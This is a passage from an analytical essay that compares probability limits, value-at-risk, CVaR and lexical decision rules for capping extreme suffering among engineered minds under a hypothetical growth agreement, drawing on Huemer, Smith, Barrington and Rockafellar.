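If the thousand settlements fail independently, the probability of any victim is 0.09995%, almost the whole budget. If a single fault would hit all of them at once, the probability is only 0.0001%, and 99.9% of the budget goes unused. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026) likewise describes adding up individual risks as an easy but conservative way to bound a joint risk, and offers a tighter estimate. A tighter estimate would create an odd incentive, though, because the growth-oriented party could claim the unused budget by proving that its settlements fail together.

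The budget has to cover time as well as space. A cap of 10⁻³ per year allows a 63% probability of at least one victim over a thousand years, if the years are independent. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg divide their budget over the steps of a finite planning period. A civilisation with no planned end would need to assign shrinking shares, for example by giving each century half of the remaining budget.

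### Why the limit favours total failure

The any-mind limit separates designs A, B and C, which an expectation limit on K cannot do.

| Design | Expected victims | P(K ≥ 1) | P(K > 10,000) | P(K > 10⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | almost 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| B | 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 0 |
| C | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The probability that design A has no victims is about e^(−1,000), or 10⁻⁴³⁴. A cap of 10⁻³ excludes design A and admits B and C. A cap of 10⁻⁶ admits only design C, which could put every mind in torment at once. The reason is a simple identity:

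P(K ≥ 1) = E[K] / (average number of victims in the futures that have any)

If two designs have the same expected number of victims, the one with the larger disasters must have the lower probability of a disaster, so it meets the limit more easily.

Rockafellar objects that a chance constraint does not take into account whether a violation is "merely inconvenience or a disaster". One mind just below the threshold counts for as much as a trillion minds far below it. Suppose that, in a population of a trillion, a flaw has a 10⁻³ probability of putting one mind below the threshold, and that this is the highest probability the constraint allows. The growth-oriented party could then install a cheaper component that fails in the same futures and puts all the other minds below the threshold too. The probability of any victim would still be 10⁻³, but the expected number of victims would rise from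 0.001 to a billion.

Partial improvements also count for little under the limit. If engineers made each mind in design A a thousand times safer, the expected number of victims would fall from 1,000 to 1, but the probability of any victim would fall only from almost 100% to 63%. Once a breach is almost certain, protecting more minds barely changes that probability. A builder who could not get p down to 10⁻¹⁵ would have no reason under the limit to reduce it at all.

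*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse and calls the former "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Models with recourse include the decisions people can make later, in response to what has happened. A welfare floor based on such a model could account for how quickly someone would rescue the victims of a failure, whereas a limit on the probability that any mind falls below the threshold does not depend on what happens to the victims afterwards.

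Part of the problem has a fairly simple fix. Charnes and colleagues distinguish constraints on a total probability, calculated before anything is known, from constraints on a conditional probability, calculated from observations so far. The parties could require that, at the start of each year, the probability of any new victim that year be at most ε, given everything known by then. The growth-oriented party would then have to keep protecting the remaining minds after the first breach. But a single fault that harmed a trillion minds at once would still count as one breach.

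Raising k changes which design the limit favours. With k at 10,000, design A passes almost any cap, because its number of victims stays close to 1,000. Design C still has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and fails only if ε is lower than that. The parties could therefore use a ladder of limits, similar to the "staircase" of cost thresholds that Rockafellar describes, with a lower permitted probability for each larger disaster:

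| Number of victims | Permitted probability |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 10⁻² |
| More than 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| More than 10⁹ | 10⁻¹² |

Designs A and B pass all three tests, and design C fails the last. A ladder with a step for every k would also cap the expected number of victims, since E[K] = P(K > 0) + P(K > 1) + P(K > 2) and so on. It would not account for how far below the threshold the victims fall, unless the parties built it on D instead of K. It also would not settle the dispute over whether any probability limit can express absolute priority for preventing extreme suffering.

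### Value-at-risk and pooled settlements

A chance constraint limits the probability of exceeding a fixed number of victims, while value-at-risk gives the number of victims that corresponds to a fixed probability. At level ε, the value-at-risk of K is the smallest number v for which P(K > v) ≤ ε. A plan therefore satisfies P(K > k) ≤ ε exactly when its value-at-risk is at most k, and the any-mind limit requires a value-at-risk of zero. At the 1% level, the value-at-risk is about 1,070 victims for design A and zero for both B and C.

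Banks use the measure widely. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005) write in *Subadditivity Re–Examined* that it became the main tool for setting the capital banks must hold against market losses after a 1996 amendment to the Basel Accord, an international agreement on bank regulation.

It can give strange results when someone combines two risks. Suppose that two settlements fail independently, each with a 0.8% chance of a million victims. Each has a value-at-risk of zero at the 1% level, so each passes a test that allows at most a 1% probability of any victim. The probability that at least one of them fails is

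1 − 0.992² = 1.59%

so together they do not pass, and their combined value-at-risk is a million victims. Nothing about either settlement has changed. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk ought to have. One of them is subadditivity, which means that the risk of a combination is never greater than the sum of the separate risks. Here the separate values add up to zero.

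One could reply that the combined test is right, because the probability of at least one victim is 1.59%. On this view, the mistake was to let each settlement use almost the whole 1% allowance. With 125 such settlements that each pass alone, the probability of at least one victim is 63%. The union bound avoids this by giving each of the two settlements half of the allowance, or 0.5%, and both would then fail the test at 0.8%.

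But dividing the budget does not remove the incentive to link failures. If both settlements, which failed the combined test when they were independent, adopt the same code and so always fail together, the probability of any victim falls from 1.59% to 0.8%, and the pair passes. The expected number of victims stays at 16,000, but the probability of two million victims rises from 0.0064% to 0.8%.

Daníelsson and colleagues defend value-at-risk for ordinary financial assets. They prove that it is subadditive far enough into the tail if the tail index is above 1, even when the assets are correlated. They consider violations a serious concern for assets that hardly change most of the time and occasionally jump, such as a currency with a fixed exchange rate that the government sometimes devalues. In their example, two assets each have an independent 0.9% chance of a sudden loss of 10. At the 1%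 level, each asset has a value-at-risk of 3.1, but an equal mixture of the two has a value-at-risk of 4.9. Their defence does little to support using value-at-risk for a welfare floor, because designs B and C also have long periods with no victims and a small chance of a sudden, enormous number of them.

### Replacing the limit with a convex one

Chance constraints make it hard for the growth-oriented party to find the best plan that meets the limit. Optimisation is much easier when the acceptable plans form a convex set, which means that any mixture of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. The plans for the two settlements don't form such a set, because putting every mind in either settlement passes the 1% test but splitting the minds between them does not. A computer that improves a plan in small steps could get stuck at one acceptable plan and never reach a better one, because the plans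 in between fail the test.

Checking a single plan can also be hard. The lecture notes *Data-driven Uncertainty Set Design* state that this is NP-hard for general distributions, so a fast general method would also solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. The usual alternative is to simulate many possible futures, but that takes too long when ε is tiny. Nemirovski and Shapiro discuss a method that looks for a plan with no violations in the simulated futures. With 200 decision variables, a 1% limit and 99% confidence, the standard formula requires 285,063 simulated futures. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁹ raises that number to about 9 trillion.

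Nemirovski and Shapiro therefore replace the chance constraint with a stricter condition that is easier to handle. Let Z be the amount by which a plan breaks a constraint, so that a positive Z is a violation. The probability of a violation is the average of a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 as Z becomes positive, which is what makes the constraint so awkward. They choose a convex function ψ that never decreases, is never negative and equals 1 at zero, so that it lies on or above the step everywhere. For any positive scale t,

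P(Z > 0) ≤ E[ψ(Z/t)]

Any plan that keeps the right-hand side at or below ε meets the original limit. If Z is a convex function of the plan in every future, and t can vary along with the plan, the new condition defines a convex set. The tightest bound comes from setting ψ(z) to the larger of 0 and 1 + z, which replaces the chance constraint with a limit on CVaR. Setting ψ(z) to e^z gives a looser bound, known as the Bernstein approximation, that is often easier to compute.

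The stricter condition rejects some plans that the original limit would allow. Nemirovski and Shapiro tested the Bernstein approximation on a portfolio of cash and 64 risky assets, looking for the highest profit that an investor could reach with 95% probability. The approximation produced a portfolio with a profit level of 5.9%, which fell short in only about 0.2% of simulations although the limit allowed 5%. They raised the profit level to 6.9% by setting the limit to 30% in the approximation and then checking the true risk by simulation. The best possible level was at most about 8.0%. A version that allowed no risk of a shortfall kept all the money in cash and earned nothing. Loosening the limit in this way is practical only when ε is large enough to check by simulation, and 10⁻⁹ is too small.

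The CVaR replacement is the least conservative convex one, but Ovalle and colleagues describe it as often quite conservative too. Deo and Murthy find that, as ε approaches zero, its effect on the optimal objective value becomes negligible for light-tailed risks, but it still worsens that value by a constant factor for heavy-tailed ones.

For a welfare floor, being conservative may be an advantage. In the any-mind limit, a violation means that K − 1 is zero or more. If we put K − 1 in place of Z, the most lenient value of t is 1, and the tightest choice of ψ then equals K. The replacement is therefore

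E[K] ≤ ε

which is the condition that the union bound gave. With ε at 10⁻³, the original limit admits designs B and C. The replacement allows only 0.001 expected victims and excludes all three designs, each by a factor of a million.

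## Can a probability limit express absolute priority for preventing extreme suffering?

People who think no gain could make up for extreme suffering may find the any-mind limit attractive, because it rejects any plan whose risk is above ε, however many flourishing minds the plan would create. But this kind of lexical view is usually stated for outcomes that are certain. It ranks one tortured life as worse than the loss of any number of good ones, and leaves open how to treat a one-in-a-million chance of a tortured life. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every obvious way of extending the view to risky choices fails.

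### Three rules for risk

Suppose a project would bring large gains but has a probability p of putting a mind below the threshold. Huemer considers three rules that someone with a lexical view might adopt.

Under zero tolerance, no gain justifies the project if p is above zero. Almost any conceivable event has some probability on our evidence, so this rule forbids nearly everything, and the growth-oriented party could not create even one mind.

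A prohibition that applies only when harm is certain has the opposite fault. Nothing is quite certain, so the rule never applies. Design A would almost surely put about 1,000 minds below the threshold, but the rule would allow it because there is a tiny chance that it would harm no one.

The remaining rule, a chance constraint, sets a limit t between 0 and 1. Large enough gains can justify a risk below t, but no gain can justify a risk above it. Huemer's objection to this rule concerns cases where people make more than one decision.

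Huemer also considers banning only intended harm, as in the doctrine of double effect, which is more lenient about harm caused as a side effect. People who were certain of their own intentions could follow even a zero-tolerance rule. Huemer doubts that people can be this certain, since some intentions might be unconscious, but notes that the ban could be limited to conscious ones. Such a ban would do little for a suffering-focused party, since nobody intends the faults in designs A, B and C. Probability would also still matter. Huemer asks how likely it must be that a person is innocent before the ban on harming the innocent protects them, and a builder who deliberately put a system under stress would have to ask how likely it is that the system can suffer.

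### Permissible apart, impermissible together

Suppose the limit is 10⁻³, and two projects with separate code and hardware each have a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁴ of putting a mind below the threshold. Each would create enough flourishing minds to justify a risk of that size. Neither project affects the other's risks or benefits, so each is permissible whether or not the other goes ahead. It seems to follow that both may go ahead. But the probability of at least one victim from the pair is about 1.8 × 10⁻³, and no gain justifies a risk above the limit, so it is wrong to go ahead with both.

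The arithmetic is the same as for the two settlements that each passed a 1% test and failed it together, but Huemer's point is about permission. The result violates a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which applies only when each act is acceptable "whether or not" the other is done. A bomb-disposal expert might be able to make a bomb safe by cutting either the red wire or the blue wire, but set it off by cutting both. That case does not violate the principle, because cutting the red wire is acceptable only if she leaves the blue one alone. The two projects do not depend on each other in this way.

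The conflict gets worse with more decisions. Suppose a regulator receives applications for settlements one at a time, and each one has an independent probability of 10⁻⁴, a tenth of the limit, of producing a victim.

| Settlements approved | Probability of at least one victim |
|---|---|
| 10 | just under 0.1% |
| 11 | 0.11% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If the regulator judges each application separately, it approves all of them, so a victim eventually becomes almost certain. If it applies the limit to the whole series, it approves ten settlements and refuses the eleventh, even though it may be identical to the first.

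Huemer thinks that applying the limit to a whole series leads to absurd results. If a ban on punishing the innocent had a probability limit of t, and courts convicted only when the probability of innocence was below a thousandth of t, they would still almost certainly exceed the limit over millions of trials. A large society could therefore hardly have criminal justice. It is also unclear whose decisions belong to the series. If every jury's verdicts count, the standard of proof must rise towards certainty as trials accumulate. If each jury counts only its own verdicts, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next case, while a new jury would need 95%. In the case of settlements, if each builder had a separate limit, the growth-oriented party could get a new allowance by founding another company.

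These difficulties are more serious for a moral theory than for an agreement. The parties to an agreement can specify which builders and which years share one limit, and use the union bound to divide it. Refusing the eleventh settlement is then no stranger than turning away a fishing boat once the fleet has caught its quota. But a quota doesn't express absolute priority. The parties accepted the risks of extreme suffering in the ten approved settlements in exchange for growth, and the refused settlement carries a risk of the same size. They bargained to reach the limit of 10⁻³, and a party with a lexical view would have preferred a lower one.

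If the limit applies to each individual's risk, the risks of two projects that endanger different minds never add up, but the limit can forbid a small expected harm while permitting a much larger one. Huemer gives the example of a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, under a rule that nobody may face more than a 10% risk of wrongful death. Shooting one man carries a 10.1% risk that he is an innocent non-combatant. Bombing a building carries a 10% risk of killing 500 innocent people. Letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroying it would certainly kill a million people, but each inhabitant's risk is 10%. The rule forbids the shooting and permits the other two. Similarly, a per-mind limit of 10⁻⁹ permits design A, with its 1,000 or so victims, but forbids creating a single mind whose risk is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹.

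Lee-Stronach proves a more general result in *Morality, Uncertainty*. Suppose a rule forbids some uncertain risks and permits others, based only on each act's own possible outcomes and their probabilities. In a sufficiently risky and varied world, the rule will give different verdicts on the same acts depending on whether we describe them one by one or as a series. This holds whether the limit is on a probability, an expectation, a variance or some other statistic, so a cap on expected victims has the same problem if it applies to each project separately. Such rules also don't rank the less harmful of two acts above the other when both are over the limit. Lee-Stronach concludes that a defensible form of absolute priority has to compare the available options with one another.

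### Ranking options by their risk

If extreme suffering has infinite disvalue, expected value can't distinguish a high risk of it from a low one, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025), describes a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. The risk of a fatal reaction is 20% for one drug, 1% for another and one in 100 million for the last. If death has infinite disvalue, all three drugs have the same expected value, and the doctor may choose any of them.

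A lexical decision rule avoids this by keeping two separate scores. In Smith's version, a death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). The rule averages each score over the possible outcomes, then compares options on the first score and uses the second only to break ties. Under this rule, the doctor must choose the safest drug.

Bartha and DesRoches use the same structure to model the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to act against serious threats. Stefánsson (2024) explains in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that their first score is −1 if a catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. The average score is minus the probability of catastrophe, so the rule always selects the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe. Ordinary costs and benefits matter only between options that tie on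 that probability. Steel and Bartha extended the model to several catastrophes that could happen together, in which case the rule minimises their expected number.

If the catastrophe is that K is at least one, the rule selects design C, as the any-mind limit tends to do. If each victim counts as one catastrophe, A, B and C tie at 1,000 expected victims, and the choice depends on the benefits of growth. Because expected numbers add up across decisions, a builder who picks the option with the fewest expected victims in each of many unrelated decisions also minimizes the expected total, so Huemer's conflict does not arise. The result is close to Vinding's use of expected values within a lexical view.

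A lexical rule would normally require building nothing, because that is normally an option and normally has the lowest risk. Lee-Stronach acknowledges that, under such a rule, the slightest prospect of doing what is right takes priority over any prospect of doing good, even a certain one. A growth-oriented party could not accept that. It might accept a narrower clause requiring it to use the design with the fewest expected victims once it has decided which minds to create. Even this could become ruinously expensive, because there is nearly always a slightly safer design.

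Bartha and DesRoches defend their model by arguing that the need to act can justify a simple lexical rule when the stakes are very high and nobody can give precise probabilities. Steel and Bartha similarly expect the rule to be a good enough approximation that may work better in practice than a model requiring precise probabilities. This is a reasonable case for using the rule in some emergencies, but it helps the parties less with a long series of settlements, because the rule would reject each one in turn.

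#### Where the catastrophe begins

Stefánsson accepts that the rule may often be useful but raises a problem with its threshold. Suppose a government counts x patients in intensive care as a catastrophe and x − 1 as merely bad. Some economic gain could then justify the risk of having x − 1 patients in intensive care. But if one unreliable expert suggests there might be x, no gain could justify the risk, although the difference is a single patient. Similarly, if a welfare floor has a threshold of −10, enough growth could justify a risk of experiences at −9.99, but no amount could justify the same risk of experiences at −10.01.

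A vague threshold causes other problems. Imagine a series of plans, each with a slightly worse possible experience than the last and a much larger gain. If no single small step crosses the threshold, each plan is better than the one before it. But the final plan clearly risks extreme suffering and the first clearly does not, so the first is also better than the last, and the ranking is circular. If the parties instead forbid both options whenever a case is unclear, they may have no permissible choice. A sharp, slightly arbitrary line is probably the least bad of these approaches for an agreement, as it is for tax bands, though it would be hard to maintain that the line marks an enormous moral difference.

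### Putting a ceiling on the value of growth

Lazar and Lee-Stronach keep ordinary expected value but cap the total value of lesser goods. Barrington (2022) illustrates this in *Deontological decision theory* with a killing that has a value of −10 million and lesser goods whose total value can never exceed 1,000. In this example, no benefit can justify a risk of killing above 1 in 10,000, but a large enough benefit can justify a smaller risk.

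If a victim of extreme suffering takes the place of the killing and growth takes the place of the lesser goods, a whole plan is better than building nothing only if

10,000,000 × E[K] < 1,000

or E[K] < 0.0001. The bound therefore implies a cap on expected victims, and it works across many decisions as long as all the growth shares the same bound. With a separate bound for each settlement, the permitted number of victims would grow with the number of settlements.

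The growth-oriented party has good reason to object to the bound. Barrington describes a charity president who will save 5 million lives by going to work, and can save one more by taking a car that costs an extra dollar to drive. If the total value of saving lives is capped at 5 million units and the first life is worth 1 million, the additional life is worth less than the dollar. A party that wants a trillion flourishing minds would likewise have to agree that the last few billion are worth almost nothing. Lee-Stronach defends such bounds by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on whether one does wrong in the process. That may explain why benefits bought with torture are worth less, but it doesn't obviously explain why a flourishing mind is worth less because many others are flourishing.

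The parties could accept a cap of 0.0001 expected victims without agreeing on any of this. The bound would matter only if they wanted a moral argument for that number.

### Ignoring negligible risks

A lexical rule would leave room for growth if it ignored small enough risks of extreme suffering. Lee-Stronach developed this approach in *Moral priorities under risk* (2017). According to Smith, Lee-Stronach ignores an outcome if its probability is low enough relative to that of the act's most likely outcome.

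Rules that ignore improbable outcomes depend on how finely people divide up the possibilities. Barrington imagines two commanders who may not risk killing civilians but may ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.003. Each wants to test a missile that has a probability of 0.004 of going astray. One commander's stray missile would hit a building with 100 people, so the rule forbids the test. The other's would hit either a building with 99 people or one with 101, each with a probability of 0.002, so that commander may ignore both outcomes and fire.

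Design B has the same loophole. Its trillion minds are divided into a million batches, and if the fault is equally likely to hit any batch, each has a 10⁻⁹ chance of being hit. A builder could ignore each batch in turn and never consider the 10⁻³ chance that one of them suffers. Comparing each outcome with the most likely one, that no fault occurs, does not help, because each batch's failure is still about a billion times less likely. The parties could agree to treat "any victim" as a single outcome, but then they would again face Huemer's problem of deciding how many projects to count together.

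#### Risk as abnormality

Smith proposes to identify negligible risks by how abnormal they are instead of how improbable. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation, given the evidence. If a sober driver in a well-maintained car has a fatal accident on a short trip, something must have gone wrong, such as a brake failure. By contrast, suppose someone picks a pill at random from a pile of 10 million, ten of which are poisoned. Picking a poisoned pill would be very unlucky, but it would need no more explanation than picking any other.

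Smith gives each possibility a degree of abnormality, ab, which is 0 for the most normal ones and higher for those that need more explanation. The central rule is that

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y)

because we can explain why one of two things happened by explaining whichever is easier. Smith's decision rule ignores outcomes above a chosen degree of abnormality and applies a lexical ranking, with ordinary probabilities, to the rest. Dividing the pill outcomes more finely cannot make the poison negligible, since each poisoned pill is as normal as the whole group. More generally, Smith proves that the verdicts stop changing once the description is fine enough.

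The same rule removes the conflict between separate and joint decisions. If a victim in settlement X would be abnormal enough to ignore, and so would a victim in settlement Y, then a victim in either one is abnormal enough to ignore too. This extends to any number of settlements, even though the chance of at least one victim grows with each settlement added. If a victim in any of the 10,000 settlements in the table would need a special explanation, the growth-oriented party could ignore a 63% chance of at least one victim. Smith acknowledges that a highly probable outcome can count as negligible on this account and calls the prospect troubling. A stricter threshold would help in some cases, and Smith would let the threshold vary with the stakes.

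The abnormality rule also treats the three designs differently, in a way that a suffering-focused party may dislike. In design A, memory corruption is random, so a mind's suffering needs no special explanation and the risk counts however small it is. In design C, engineers may have tested the shared code so thoroughly that a hidden flaw would be very surprising, and the rule could then ignore the possibility that all trillion minds end up in torment.

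In *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith answers three objections to this approach from Lundgren and Stefánsson, who are sceptical of ignoring small risks in general. Their first objection is that the approach can treat two options as equally good even when the only difference is that one is worse in an ignored case. Smith suggests using ordinary expected value to break such ties, which solves that problem. But this tie-breaker would not stop a builder from choosing an option with a slightly larger benefit and a much worse ignored case.

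Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that many diseases are abnormal but cheap to treat, so it would be foolish to ignore them. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite may ignore Lyme disease when booking a trip, but a bite or a rash would change that. For engineered minds, this dependence on evidence would give the growth-oriented party an unfortunate reason not to look for signs of distress.

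Their last objection is that the approach can ignore the most severe dangers, such as building materials that release unusually high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. Smith answers that knowing the average level is low does not make a high reading abnormal, though a thorough test with a clean result might. Smith accepts that the rule may ignore some extreme possibilities, and thinks it is right to do so. A shopper choosing a route to the supermarket, for example, need not consider a slightly higher chance of colliding with a diplomat whose absence from peace talks leads to nuclear war. That is sensible for shopping, but a suffering-focused party is negotiating about rare catastrophes, so it is unlikely to accept a rule that lets the other side disregard them.

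Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that any rule for ignoring small risks either leads people to ignore things they should not, such as a person's certain death, or is impossible for people with limited information to apply. Stefánsson also argues that a precautionary rule may permit each chemical in a set but not the whole set, so a regulator cannot apply it safely without remembering every past decision and foreseeing every future one. A shared budget reduces this burden, because the regulator needs to know only how much of it remains.

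### Filtering options before choosing

Barrington argues that existing models of absolute priority all fail in at least one way. Assigning infinite disvalue to an outcome makes every risk of it unacceptable. Ignoring small probabilities makes some risks acceptable, but with infinite disvalue the model still counts one death as being as bad as billions. A lexical ranking that ignores small risks can count billions of deaths as worse than one, but if it ignores the risks from two otherwise identical cars, it is indifferent between them even when one is fairly safe and the other far safer. Lazar and Lee-Stronach's bound handles all of these cases but fails in the charity example.

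Barrington's alternative, called Filtered Maximization, has two stages. The first counts only violations of duty and removes every option whose expected duty value is below a cut-off, whatever its benefits. If a killing counts as −10 million and the cut-off is −1,000, an option can carry at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing one person, or a 1 in 20,000 risk of killing two. The second stage chooses the remaining option with the highest expected value overall, counting both the benefits and the remaining risks of killing, so the safer of two otherwise equal cars always ranks higher.

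If each victim of extreme suffering counts as −10 million, the filter is again a cap of 0.0001 expected victims. It excludes designs A, B and C, and no amount of promised growth can readmit them. The parties could also base the filter on D instead of K. In the second stage, the agreement could require the growth-oriented party to count each expected victim at a stated weight, so that it still has a reason to reduce risks below the cap.

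Barrington presents the filter as applying to each act, so Lee-Stronach's result applies to it as well. Three settlements with 0.00005 expected victims each would pass the filter if assessed separately, but their combined total would exceed the cap. To cover many decisions, the parties would have to apply the cap to the whole plan and give each settlement a share. As with any cap on expected victims, the shares would add up correctly even if the settlements had faults in common.

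Barrington does not say what to do when the filter removes every option. This could easily happen after a plan has begun. For example, a builder might discover a flaw in minds that are already running, and repairing them, pausing them and leaving them alone might each exceed the cap. The agreement would need a separate rule for such cases. A lexical ranking would be more useful here than at the planning stage, because building nothing is no longer an option. The rule could require the builder to choose the course with the fewest expected victims.

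## Limiting the average of the worst outcomes (conditional value-at-risk)

A cap on expected victims treats designs A, B and C alike, and a cap on the probability of any victim favours the design with the largest disasters. A limit on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) responds to both the probability of bad outcomes and their size. To calculate the CVaR of total suffering, S, the parties rank the possible futures from worst to best, go down the list until they have covered a fraction β of the probability, and average S over that part of the list. The limit then requires that

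CVaR_β(S) ≤ c

where c is the cap. They could put K or D in place of S.

The measure comes from finance, where it is also called expected shortfall. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, developed a way to find investment portfolios with a low CVaR. They list three common levels, corresponding to tail fractions of 10%, 5% and 1%.

### The formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that

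CVaR_β(S) = min over t of { t + E[(S − t)⁺] / β }

Here t is a trial cut-off, in units of suffering. The term (S − t)⁺ is the amount by which suffering exceeds the cut-off in a given future, or zero if it doesn't. E averages this excess over all futures, and dividing by β spreads it over only the worst fraction β of the probability.

To see why the minimum gives the right answer, suppose we raise t by one unit. That adds 1 to the total but lowers the expected excess by about P(S > t), which subtracts P(S > t)/β. Raising t therefore lowers the total as long as the probability that suffering exceeds t is above β. The best t is the value-at-risk, where that probability has fallen to β. At that t, the last term is the average excess in the worst futures, so adding t gives the average suffering in those futures.

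Any other t gives a figure that is too high, so the growth-oriented party can show that a plan complies by finding a single t for which the total is at most c. The formula also avoids the main computational problem with chance constraints, because if S is a convex function of the plan in every future, then CVaR and the set of acceptable plans are convex too.

Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that the distribution of losses has no jumps. Designs B and C break this assumption because K is either zero or at least a million. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, explain that CVaR may then have to count only part of an outcome's probability. For example, with six equally likely outcomes and a tail fraction of 5/12, CVaR counts the two worst outcomes in full and half the probability of the third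 worst.

In design B with β at 1%, the worst 1% of the probability consists of the 0.1% in which the fault occurs and 0.9% in which nobody suffers. The CVaR of K is therefore 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 100,000. Looser definitions give very different answers because the value-at-risk is zero. The average over all futures at or above it is 1,000 victims, while the average over futures strictly above it is 1,000,000. An agreement should therefore include the formula, not just a phrase such as "the average of the worst cases".

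### Four axioms for a measure of risk

A risk measure is coherent if it has the four properties that Artzner and colleagues proposed, including subadditivity. In the table, R is the measure, S and S′ are the suffering from two plans or two parts of a plan, and a and λ are fixed numbers.

| Property | Condition | Meaning for suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If S ≤ S′ in every future, R(S) ≤ R(S′) | Reducing suffering in some futures, and raising it in none, cannot increase the risk |
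| Translation invariance | R(S + a) = R(S) + a | Suffering that is certain to occur adds its full amount to the risk |
| Positive homogeneity | R(λS) = λR(S) for λ > 0 | Doubling the suffering in every future doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | R(S + S′) ≤ R(S) + R(S′) | Two settlements together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |

CVaR has all four properties, and so does the expectation. Value-at-risk lacks subadditivity.

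Sarykalin and colleagues point out that some familiar measures fail monotonicity. One is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose a design is certain to cause 1,000 units of suffering, and an engineer finds a repair that has a 50% chance of preventing all of it. The repair lowers the mean to 500 but raises the standard deviation from 0 to 500, so the mean plus two standard deviations rises from 1,000 to 1,500. Under a cap on that measure, the repair could put the builder in breach even though it can only reduce suffering.

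Translation invariance has a further use in finance, where a bank can offset a risk by setting aside cash. A cash reserve does not relieve a mind's suffering, so for a welfare floor the property only ensures that known suffering counts in full.

Positive homogeneity is easier to dispute, since someone might think that a disaster ten times as large is more than ten times as bad. But measures without it can depend on the units. *Some Studies on Stochastic Optimization based Quantitative Risk Management* (Hu, 2025) describes the entropic risk measure, which for losses is the logarithm of E[e^K]. For design B, this measure gives about a million victims if the parties count K in individual minds, but the equivalent of about 1,000 if they count in trillions of minds, so they would have to negotiate the unit as well as the cap.

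Because CVaR is subadditive, the parties can divide a CVaR budget among settlements even if their failures are correlated, just as the union bound lets them divide a probability budget. Independent settlements will usually use less than the whole budget. In the earlier example, two settlements each have a 0.8% chance of a million victims, so each has a CVaR of 800,000 at a tail fraction of 1%. Their combined CVaR is 1,006,400 if they fail independently, but 1.6 million if they adopt the same code and always fail together. Linking the settlements therefore makes a CVaR limit harder to meet, unlike the any-mind limit, which linking made easier to meet.

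### The three designs and the choice of β

For design A, K is approximately normal, with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 31.6. When β is 1%, Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for normal distributions gives a CVaR of the mean plus 2.67 standard deviations, or about 1,084 victims.

| Tail fraction β | CVaR of K, design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the plain expectation) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
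| 10⁻² | about 1,084 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻³ | about 1,110 | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | about 1,130 | 10⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 1,160 | 10⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 1,200 | 10⁶ | 10¹² |

With β at 1%, a cap of 50,000 would admit design A and exclude B and C. The any-mind limit at 10⁻³ does the reverse. A party that mainly fears a catastrophe would probably prefer the CVaR limit, but that limit admits design A, which is almost certain to put about a thousand minds below the threshold.

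Designs B and C tie at 1% because all of their harm lies inside the tail. The rest of the tail consists of futures without victims, so CVaR is just the expected number of victims divided by β. More generally, for any S that is never negative,

E[S] ≤ CVaR_β(S) ≤ E[S]/β

The upper bound comes from setting t to zero in the formula, which makes the total E[S]/β. The minimum over t cannot be higher. The lower bound holds because β is at most 1, so (S − t)⁺/β is at least S − t in every future. The total is therefore at least t + E[S] − t = E[S] for every t.

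The two bounds show that a CVaR cap weighs rare harm more heavily than routine harm. Suppose β is 1% and the cap is 100,000 victims. If failures harm minds independently, the cap allows about 99,000 expected victims, but if all the harm comes from a rare shared fault, it allows only 1,000. Each expected victim of the rare fault therefore counts about a hundred times as much toward the cap as one from independent failures.

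CVaR also does not change when outcomes change only outside the tail. If the worst 1% of futures each contain 100,000 victims and the others contain none, CVaR is 100,000. It would still be 100,000 if every other future also had 100,000 victims, although the expected number would have risen from 1,000 to 100,000. The parties could account for such changes by capping a weighted average of the expectation and CVaR. With equal weights, this average would be 50,500 in the original case and 100,000 in the altered one. Hu's review covers a family of measures that includes these averages. Each measure in the family gives outcomes above the cut-off t more weight than those below it, and CVaR is the case where the smaller weight is zero.

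#### How small β should be

Designs B and C have different CVaRs only when β is below 10⁻³, the probability of B's fault. B's tail then consists entirely of futures with a million victims, so its CVaR stops rising. C's CVaR keeps rising until β reaches 10⁻⁹, when it equals the whole population. The levels commonly used in finance are far too large to show any difference between a fault that harms a million minds and one that harms a trillion.

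A very small β also has a drawback, because raising a fault's probability has no effect on CVaR once that probability exceeds β. With β at 10⁻⁶, design B has a CVaR of a million whether its fault has a probability of 10⁻³ or 50%. As β approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome, regardless of that outcome's probability.

The parties could therefore cap CVaR at more than one level. Suppose they allow a CVaR of up to 200,000 victims at 1% and up to 10 million at 10⁻⁶. Designs A and B pass both tests, but design C fails the one at 10⁻⁶. If the fault in design B became ten times more likely, its CVaR at 1% would rise to a million and it would fail the 1% test. Sarykalin and colleagues recommend a similar idea, mixed CVaR, which gives different weights to different parts of the distribution.

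#### Heavy tails again

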